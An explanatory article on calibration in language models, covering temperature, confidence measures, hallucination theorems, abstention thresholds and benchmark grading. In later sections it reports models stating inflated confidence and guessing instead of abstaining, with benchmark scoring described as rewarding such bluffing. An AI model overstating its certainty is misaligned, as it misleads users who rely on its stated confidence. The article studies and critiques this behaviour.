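# Calibration in language models, and whether keeping probability spread over several answers makes them more reliable

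## What calibration and spread of probability mean in a language model

A large language model is a program that learns from text to predict what comes next. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, which gives a probability distribution over the answers it might give to a question. The reader normally sees only one of those answers, with little sign of how probable the others were. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Glenn Brier proposed one of the standard measures of calibration in 1950 for checking weather forecasts.

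Accuracy alone leaves out something a user needs. Two models may each be right 90% of the time, yet the more useful one is the one whose confidence drops on the wrong tenth, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, argue. They looked through the public reports on nine recent models and model families, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found a calibration figure in none of them. (They offer this as an illustration and not a full survey; the older GPT-4 report did include one.)

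One proposed way to reduce confident errors is to keep a model's probability spread over several answers. Confident errors are wrong answers that a model gives, without abstaining, with high stated or implied confidence. Whether this works depends a good deal on what "spread" refers to and where the confidence is measured.

### From scores to probabilities

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain in a tutorial on randomness in AI agents. A function named softmax then turns the scores $z_i$ into probabilities:

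$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, and at $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own probabilities.

St Louis hosted the 1904 Olympic Games. Chicago and Paris are both natural mistakes, because Chicago was due to host before organisers moved the Games, and Paris hosted in 1900. Suppose a model asked for the 1904 host gives St Louis, Chicago and Paris scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, each name is a single token, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The exponentials of the scores are 6, 3 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At $T = 0.5$ every score doubles and the exponentials become 36, 9 and 1. At $T = 2$ every score halves and the exponentials become 2.45, 1.73 and 1.

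| Temperature | St Louis | Chicago | Paris | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.04 |

Temperature can also be applied directly to the probabilities, without the scores. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, express it as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and dividing by the new total. At $T = 0.5$, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are squared to give 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and each is then divided by 0.46.

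The last column holds the usual measure of spread, entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability. With three answers, it reaches its maximum of about 1.10 when they are equally likely. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, use the same three probabilities for a prediction about interest rates and also get 0.90. They point out that entropy cannot be used to detect an error when a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, because entropy is low in that case too.

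A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at $T = 1$ this model answers Chicago in about three runs out of ten. ($T = 0$ would mean dividing by zero, and most software treats that setting as greedy decoding.) Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so greedy decoding picks St Louis at every setting. Top-p sampling, also common, drops the least likely candidates. A threshold of 0.9 removes Paris, and the probabilities of St Louis and Chicago are rescaled to two thirds and one third.

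Answers usually contain many tokens. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of those probabilities instead. Temperature affects the choice of each token, and each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so one unlikely choice near the start can change the rest of the text.

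The symbol $T$ is also used in a different method with a confusingly similar name, temperature scaling. After training, engineers fit $T$ on questions with known answers so that the model's probabilities match its accuracy. This changes the model's confidence in its chosen answer but not the answer itself. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list temperature scaling among the standard methods for correcting overconfident networks.

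### Four places to read a model's confidence

The model's confidence in St Louis, measured by its **token probabilities**, is 0.60. This figure usually stays the same when a developer changes the sampling temperature, because common inference software and the OpenAI interface typically report probabilities computed at $T = 1$, whatever temperature produced the text (*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, 2025).

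**Agreement among sampled answers** is a different quantity, which measures how often the model gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly. Asked 100 times, the model answers St Louis about 78 times at $T = 0.5$, about 47 times at $T = 2$, and every time under greedy decoding. Agreement therefore depends on both the model and the sampling settings. If the answers are whole sentences, measuring agreement also requires grouping those that mean the same thing. Semantic entropy is the entropy over such groups.

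**Stated confidence** is what the model writes about its own certainty, as a number or as a hedge such as "probably". The model generates these words by the same next-token process as the answer, and nothing forces the written number to equal 0.60. Stated confidence can be close to useless. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, write near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether their answers are right or wrong.

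Finally, a prompt can ask for **a list of answers with a probability for each**. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model to do this in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*. One of its outputs for a medical case is tuberculosis 0.40, pneumonia 0.30, bronchitis 0.30. These numbers are also generated text, so they may not add up to 1. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) has models rate every option of a multiple-choice question, and divides each rating by the total when the sum is not 1.

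The middle column below shows invented but plausible values of the four readings for the 1904 question. The right-hand column shows real values from *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which measured all four on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, using factual questions with exactly one right answer.

| Reading | St Louis, invented example | Llama 3.1 70B, measured average |
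|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 60% | 77.6% |
| Agreement among samples | 78% (at T = 0.5) | 51.3% |
| Stated confidence | 95% | 94.8% |
| Top answer in a list | 70% | 81.9% |
| Share of answers that were right | | 48.0% |

The same model's confidence on the same questions looks either nearly realistic or very overconfident, depending on how it is measured. Asking the model for alternatives lowered its written confidence by 13 points, but that confidence was still far too high. Agreement between its answers came closest to its actual accuracy here, though a match on average does not show that the confidence is right for each answer.

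The token probability a model gives an answer can depend on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 pairings. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its right-or-wrong label fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. The mean token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of the 20 pairings, this change reversed whether token probability or stated confidence had the lower calibration error. A finding that a model's token probabilities are better calibrated than its stated confidence is therefore incomplete without the prompt used to measure them.

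### Calibration, discrimination and their measures

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing at random, and 1 means perfect separation.

Calibration error needs groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $N$ answers into groups $B_m$ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size:

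$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score skips the groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose three models give the same ten answers, seven of them right, and differ only in the confidence they assign to those answers.

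| Answer | Outcome | Always 70% | Varied | Always 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 2 | right | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 3 | right | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 5 | right | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 6 | right | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 7 | right | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 8 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
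| **ECE** | | **0** | **0.08** | **0.25** |
| **Brier score** | | **0.21** | **0.08** | **0.27** |
| **AUROC** | | **0.50** | **0.93** | **0.50** |

The varied model gets all six of its answers at 0.90 right, a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy. It gets one of its four answers at 0.30 right, a gap of 0.05. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. The squared error is 0.01 for each of the six answers at 0.90, 0.49 for the right answer at 0.30, and 0.09 for each of the three wrong ones. These add up to 0.82, an average of 0.082.

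The model that always writes 70% has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model can push its ECE toward zero by always predicting its overall accuracy. The Brier score exposes this problem because it is a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster gives the true probabilities. But it combines calibration and discrimination into one number. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every number in the "Varied" column would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.93. A study that gives only one of the three measures can mislead, and ECE also changes with the choice of groups.

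The number of confident errors similarly depends on the cut-off. If "confident" means 90% or more, the always-95% model makes three confident errors and the other two make none. If the cut-off is 60%, the always-70% model also makes three.

### Missing knowledge, ambiguous questions and several right answers

In the 1904 example, the question is clear and has one answer, but the model spreads probability over several answers because its knowledge is incomplete. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and more training or consulting an encyclopedia could remove it.

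The question "Which city hosted the Olympics in 1984?" has two correct answers, because Los Angeles held the summer Games and Sarajevo the winter ones. A model that knows both facts should still divide its probability between them, since the question could refer to either Games. Uncertainty that comes from the input is called aleatoric, and learning more Olympic history does not reduce it. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, give other examples from a public collection of ambiguous questions. The name for mixing up the letters of a word could be "dyslexia" or "anagram". The most common rock in the Earth's crust is granite under the continents and mafic rock under the oceans. The paper reports that uncertainty scores track errors closely on clear questions but only weakly on ambiguous ones, as one would expect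 if part of the uncertainty comes from the question rather than from missing knowledge. It puts the share of ambiguous questions in TriviaQA, a standard trivia test, at roughly 16%.

One practical way to tell whether uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question or a gap in the model's knowledge is to clarify the question and measure the uncertainty again. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), clarification cut the uncertainty score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 1.34 to 0.44 on questions labelled as ambiguous. Among the labelled causes, uncertainty fell most for ambiguity and least for gaps in knowledge.

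A clear question can also have several right answers. Wang and colleagues compare two questions about headache pills. The model gets 18 of 20 sampled answers right on each. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, it gives acetaminophen 18 times, and the agreement score is 0.9. Asked to name any over-the-counter drug for a headache, it gives acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times, and the score drops to 0.3. The model is just as accurate on the second question, but looks unreliable by this measure. Across many questions, as the number of right answers went from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7% while its agreement fell from 51.3% to 35.9%.

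A single medical visit can raise one question with a single correct answer and another with several. Puri and colleagues describe a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen. The cause may be appendicitis or a kidney stone, and in their example only one diagnosis is true, so the probabilities of the diagnoses must sum to at most 1. The doctor may also order a blood count and a urine test. Both are correct things to order, so each can have a 90% chance of being appropriate.

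An even split between two answers may call for looking something up, asking the user what they meant, or giving both answers, depending on its cause. The entropy is 0.69 nats in every case, and ECE and the Brier score do not separate the causes either. Much of the research avoids this problem by using trivia questions with one accepted answer, a limitation that Yang and colleagues stress in their survey. They add that treating varied answers as a warning sign makes little sense for a request such as "Tell me a joke", where a model with only one answer would be defective.

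### Three claims inside "keeping probability spread helps"

People who say that models should keep their options open may mean any of three things, and an experiment that tests one is not necessarily evidence about the others.

They may mean that the model should keep a **spread in belief**, with an internal distribution of something like 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 rather than 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. According to Puri and colleagues, post-training, the later stage that makes a raw text predictor follow instructions or solve checkable tasks, often collapses the distribution onto one dominant answer. Whether this is harmful depends on what the model knows. If it is right on only 60% of such questions, 0.98 is overconfident. But if further training has taught it the host cities, 0.98 is better, because the old spread would understate how often it is now right.

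People who refer to spread may mean **spread in the emitted text**. Raising the temperature to 2 makes the model answer Chicago in a third of its runs, but each of those answers can sound just as certain as before, so someone who asks once learns nothing about the alternatives. The added variety also doesn't necessarily cover more of the right answers, since Verine and colleagues show that high temperatures also move probability onto tokens that no sensible text would contain. Listing several candidates in one answer also increases spread in the output, but it is a rather different intervention from raising the temperature because the reader can see the alternatives.

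Or they may mean **honest reporting of spread**, which doesn't require the answers to vary. Under greedy decoding, the model could write "St Louis, about 60% sure" every time. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly treats calibration as a model's faithful description of its own expected behaviour. This description can be improved on its own. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated accuracy from the model's internal activity and steered the written confidence toward that estimate, which lowered the calibration error.

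Even if a model accurately reports the probability it assigns to an answer, that probability may be wrong. If the model is right on only 40% of the questions where its top answer has probability 0.6, then reporting "60%" overstates how likely the answer is to be correct.

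## What theory predicts about spread, accuracy and confident errors

Suppose the probabilities in the 1904 example are correct, so that over many questions with the same 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 split, each answer is right as often as its probability implies. A model that always gives its top answer is then right 60% of the time. If it instead draws an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, the draw matches the truth 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46). Sampling at T = 2 lowers this to 40%, and sampling at T = 0.5 raises it to 53%. No temperature gets it above 60%, because every draw of Chicago or Paris replaces an answer that was more likely to be right.

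Reporting the spread does not lower accuracy, because the model still gives its top answer. If that answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model writes "60%", its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 (lower is better). If it writes "95%", the expected score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36.

| What the model does | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Top answer, "60% sure" | 60% | 0.24 |
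| Top answer, "95% sure" | 60% | 0.36 |
| Random draw, with the drawn answer's own probability | 46% | 0.22 |
| Random draw, always "95% sure" | 46% | 0.49 |

So reporting confidence honestly doesn't reduce accuracy, but drawing the answer at random from the spread lowers it by 14 points in this example. The random draw with honest confidence is wrong more often than the honest top answer, yet it has a slightly better Brier score, because a low-confidence answer such as "Paris, 10%" usually receives only a small penalty. A model that always named a city it knew to be wrong, with 0% confidence, would get a perfect score of 0. A training reward built on the Brier score therefore also needs a term for being correct, since the score measures only the quality of the stated confidence.

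All of this applies to a reader who sees only one answer. If the reader sees both St Louis and Chicago, one of them is right 90% of the time.

### Why honest probabilities score best

Let $q$ be the true chance that an answer is right and $r$ the confidence the model reports. The expected Brier score is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

The model can't change $q(1-q)$ by reporting a different number. The other term, $(r-q)^2$, is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero only when $r = q$, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. In the example, writing 95% instead of 60% adds 0.35², or about 0.12.

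The log score is another proper rule. The penalty is $-\ln r$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-r)$ for a wrong one, and the expected penalty is again lowest at $r = q$. For the St Louis answer, the expected penalty is 0.67 at an honest 60% and 1.23 at 95%. The two rules differ most on confident errors. The Brier penalty for a wrong answer is at most 1, while the log penalty is 6.9 at 99.9% confidence and grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%.

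Some natural-looking scores do not have this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), a model with a 60% chance of being right would average a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% and only 0.40 for reporting 100%. Training on that score would therefore teach the model to exaggerate its confidence.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses the log score to teach language models to predict text. For each token in the text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Pretraining therefore favours probabilities that match how often people write each continuation, which can differ from how likely that continuation is to be true.

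### Splitting the Brier score

Sort the answers into groups that share the same confidence. Group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ answers, confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and $\bar{a}$ is the accuracy over all answers. The Brier score then splits exactly into

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar{a})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}_{\text{base uncertainty}}$$

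The calibration term is a penalty for confidence that does not match accuracy. Resolution is a credit for sorting the answers into groups whose accuracy differs, so it is close in spirit to discrimination. Base uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right overall. For the three models with ten answers each from the previous section, the split looks like this:

| | Always 70% | Varied | Always 95% |
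|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration penalty | 0 | 0.007 | 0.0625 |
| Resolution credit | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| **Brier score** | **0.21** | **0.082** | **0.2725** |

A model that always states 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time, has no calibration penalty, but it also has no resolution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) gives the similar example of a weather forecaster who predicts the annual average chance of rain every day.

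A general increase in spread can therefore improve calibration without improving resolution. Changing every "95%" to "70%", for example, turns the third model into the first one, which removes the calibration penalty but leaves the resolution at zero. Resolution improves only if the model's confidence falls on the questions it gets wrong and stays high on the ones it gets right.

### Why a calibrated text predictor produces falsehoods

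Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala asked how often a model should be expected to hallucinate even under ideal conditions. They assumed training text without errors, a world that does not change, at most one fact per document, and no prompt. They considered arbitrary facts, which a reader cannot work out from other facts. One example is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday.

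Some of the lunches that people will post about next are missing from the training data. Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimated the share of such unseen items as roughly the share of training items that appear exactly once. If half of the lunch posts in the training data appear once, about half of future posts will describe a lunch the model has never seen. A model calibrated to this kind of text must therefore produce unseen lunches about half of the time. But it cannot distinguish the unseen lunches that took place from the vastly more numerous combinations of person, food, place and day that never happened, so nearly all of the new lunches it produces will be false.

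The simplest version of the theorem holds with at least 99% probability over training sets of $n$ documents:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Miscalibration here ranges from 0 to 1. It compares the model's probabilities with how often statements occur in real text, using groups of statements to which the model gives similar probability. The fraction is tiny when false statements far outnumber true ones, and the last term is 0.007 for a million documents.

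The bound cannot be much higher than this. Kalai and Vempala construct a calibrated model that hallucinates at about the once-seen rate and no more. It memorises the facts in the training data and spreads the remaining probability evenly over everything it has not seen. (They describe it as neither efficient nor a good language model.)

### From generating text to judging it

The lunch theorem has no prompts and no option of saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add both in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Their main step is to turn the problem of producing valid text into the problem of recognising it, which learning theorists already understand well.

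Let $E$ be the set of plausible but wrong replies and $V$ the set of valid ones. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid replies drawn from the training distribution and half are wrong replies picked evenly from $E$. Any language model can take this test. It marks a reply as valid if it gives that reply a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an error otherwise. The result links the two abilities:

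$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's generated replies that are wrong.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of items it misjudges on the "is it valid?" test. The factor 2 is there because wrong replies fill only half of the test. A wrong reply that the model marks as valid has a generation probability above $1/|E|$ but makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test items.
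- $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration at one threshold. Take all replies to which the model gives a probability above $1/|E|$. $\delta$ is the gap between how often the model produces replies from this set and how often they occur in the training distribution.

One example is a person whose birthday is absent from the training data, assuming that people who write about birthdays always give a date. There are 364 wrong dates, and the valid replies are the true date and "I don't know", so $|V|/|E|$ is 2/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it marks every date as an error. This is correct for the wrong dates, which make up half of the test, and incorrect for the true date, which makes up the other half, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is 0.5. No reply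 is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 0.0055 = 99.45%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

For a whole population of arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues recover the once-seen rule. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model, meaning one that has been through pretraining only, should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. In the exact statement, which holds with 99% probability,

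$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $E_c$ is the set of wrong answers to question $c$, and $\text{sr}$, the singleton rate, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by $N$. Because $N$ counts statements, not people, 200 birthdays that each appear once among 1,000 birthday statements give a singleton rate of 20%. The correction terms matter when $N$ is small. At that singleton rate, they lower the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20% to about 8% with a million examples, but by only about one point with a billion.

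The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives a nearly matching upper limit here too. It describes a calibrated model that recalls every answer it has seen, outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses evenly. This model's error rate is close to the singleton rate.

The once-seen rule fits some hallucinations better than others. Country capitals appear many times in any large text collection, and models rarely get them wrong. References to books and articles also tend to appear several times, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues attribute such cases to models that represent the material poorly, which also makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ large. Their clearest example is the trigram model, a design from the 1980s and 1990s that predicts each word from only the previous two.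 "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model makes the same prediction for both. The correct continuations are "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half of the time, however much text it was trained on.

The trigram result holds whatever the value of $\delta$, but the bounds that subtract $\delta$ are informative only if it is small. The log loss tends to make it so. Let $A$ be the set of replies above the threshold, with total probability $\hat{p}(A)$ in the model and $p(A)$ in the training distribution. Multiply the model's probability for every reply in $A$ by a factor $s$, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. The loss changes by

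$$-p(A)\ln s + \ln\bigl(1 + (s-1)\,\hat{p}(A)\bigr)$$

and the slope of this expression at $s = 1$ is $\hat{p}(A) - p(A)$, whose size is $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small adjustment would lower the loss, and training has not finished its work. This argument needs a model flexible enough to make the adjustment. Kalai and colleagues also cite GPT-4, whose base version was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

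### Two things that calibration can refer to

The birthday example shows how calibration can cause falsehoods, as these theorems seem to imply, and still protect people from them, which is why most people want it.

A model that always replies "I don't know" when asked for the same unknown birthday makes no errors. It gives that reply probability 1, far above the threshold, while people who write about birthdays never give it in this example, so $\delta$ is 1. The lower bound falls to 1 − 0.0055 − 1, which is below zero, and no longer requires any errors. The model avoids falsehoods by not imitating human text. Kalai and colleagues accept this consequence, and point out that a system that used a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Any such system, they add, must be badly calibrated in their sense.

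In the theorems, a model is calibrated if it produces each kind of statement about as often as people write it, whereas users care whether its reported confidence is accurate, so that 60% of the answers labelled "60%" are right. The model that knows nothing and picks a random date is calibrated in the first sense. It would also be calibrated in the second if it added "with probability 1/365" to each date. Without that label, "3 July" looks as certain as any other statement in the conversation.

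The theorems therefore set a minimum rate for falsehoods but not for confident errors, at least if confidence means the model's own probability. The random date has a probability of only 0.3%, but it becomes a confident error when the model samples it and the text gives no sign of how improbable it was. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the real date is in autumn. The disagreement shows how uncertain the model was, but someone who asked once would have seen only one date.

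Well-calibrated reported confidence does not guarantee few errors either. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error alongside accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could get every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. If the same model got every question right at 0% confidence, its calibration error would be the highest possible.

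According to theoretical work that Kalai and colleagues summarise, a model that generalises beyond its training data must, for broad classes of formal languages, either produce some invalid output or fail to produce some valid output. If such a model's emitted text keeps the full spread of valid answers, it will therefore also include some invalid ones.

### When to answer and when to abstain

A calibrated probability becomes useful when someone has to decide whether to answer at all. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a chance $q$ of being right can expect $q - (1-q)L$ points from answering. This is above zero exactly when

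$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

An equivalent scheme gives $t$ points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The last two columns below apply the rule to the St Louis answer, which has a 60% chance of being right.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected points from answering at q = 0.6 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | answer |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.2 | answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | abstain |
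| 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | abstain |

If the model assigns a 95% probability to an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, it answers in every row and loses an average of 3 points per question in the last one. If it assigns 60%, it answers in the first two rows and abstains in the others. Its preferred answer is St Louis in every row, so the benefit of the accurate probability comes entirely from abstaining in the later rows.

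The rule also provides a test for overconfidence. A model that answers only when its chance of being right is above $t$, and otherwise abstains for a score of 0, cannot have a negative average score in the long run. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on trivia questions and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. At $L = 3$ and $L = 9$, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

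### Grading that rewards guessing

At $L = 0$ the threshold is 0, so it is always worth guessing. Most tests of language models are graded this way, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that under this rule guessing scores better on average than abstaining, whatever the model believes, even if the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. They compare models to students in an exam without negative marking, who have no reason to leave a question blank. They argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining, and that later training has not removed them because of this grading. Developers choose data, methods and model versions partly by test scores, which favour models that guess when unsure.

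Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing models, from four leaderboards as of June 2025. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include the science test GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its suggested scores are 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some factual errors, so "I don't know" may score lower than an answer containing errors. Several of the ten benchmarks use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long wrong answers as correct, which further rewards bluffing.

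A comparison of two OpenAI models shows how much the grading can hide. Both models answered the 4,326 trivia questions in SimpleQA twice, first with no mention of scoring and then with an instruction to make their best guess.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
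| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When the prompt does not mention scoring, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, despite making more than three times as many errors. Deducting even a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy without that instruction came from abstaining rather than from being less able to answer the questions.

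Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in established benchmarks instead of adding separate hallucination tests that few people look at. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often and one that rarely does can each score best at some value of $L$, but when the question states the penalty, a single model can score best at every value by adjusting how often it abstains. They also report that a simple check on whether two answers agree lowers plain accuracy when the scoring is hidden, but improves the score at every penalty once the prompt states it.

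### Objections and replies

Some of the objections concern how the theorems treat truth. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework, any statement that can occur in the source of the training text counts as a fact. The framework also assumes that after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for arbitrary facts, such as what someone had for lunch, but it fails where there is a pattern to learn. A model can correctly write "17 < 124398" without having seen it. Kalai and Vempala exclude such systematic facts from the theorem, and concede that many real facts lie between the arbitrary and the systematic. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model could learn the habit and invent fewer false lunches. They also acknowledge that documents containing several connected facts might bring the real hallucination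 rate below their bound.

Das and Srivastava also question whether calibration itself causes hallucination. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In the same framework, everything in the training data is true, so a model can hallucinate only if it innovates, and if it does innovate, it will almost certainly hallucinate. Calibration matters because it forces a model to innovate when the training data is incomplete. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new statements. Under the weaker of Kalai and Vempala's two sets of assumptions, the lower bound on the hallucination rate shrinks as the training data grows and eventually rules nothing out, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava prove a bound that does not shrink in this way.

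Xu and colleagues make a more pessimistic claim, that no language model can ever be free of hallucinations. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes their 2024 proof, which defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model and a computable function that gives the true answers. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and OpenAI's web summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, explains that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Both positions can hold because they define hallucination differently. Answering "I don't know" would seem to count as a hallucination if the term covers any failure to match the true answer, but not if it covers only false statements. OpenAI agrees that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no answer anyone could find.

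Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind current language models, must continue the text and has no way to withhold a reply. In their view, its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is in text rather than the model's knowledge, so no change in grading can train it to abstain when it should. As evidence, they cite their own experiments with an external checker that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks those it cannot confirm. They report that the checker stopped all false answers.

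Part of this objection does not apply to Kalai and colleagues, who also trace hallucinations to pretraining and blame grading only for their persistence. The success of an external checker also does not show that nothing else can work. A model can write "I don't know" as it writes any other text, and the SimpleQA figures suggest that it can, to some extent, do so at the right moments. When the prompt did not mention scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% of the questions and got about 43% of those right. Telling it to guess added answers to another 61.7% of the questions but raised the share of all questions it got right by only 5.8 points. If the instruction changed little else, the model would have been right on only about 9% of the questions it had declined. Ackermann and Emanuilov would probably call this a learned pattern and not knowledge, but a user benefits from it either way.

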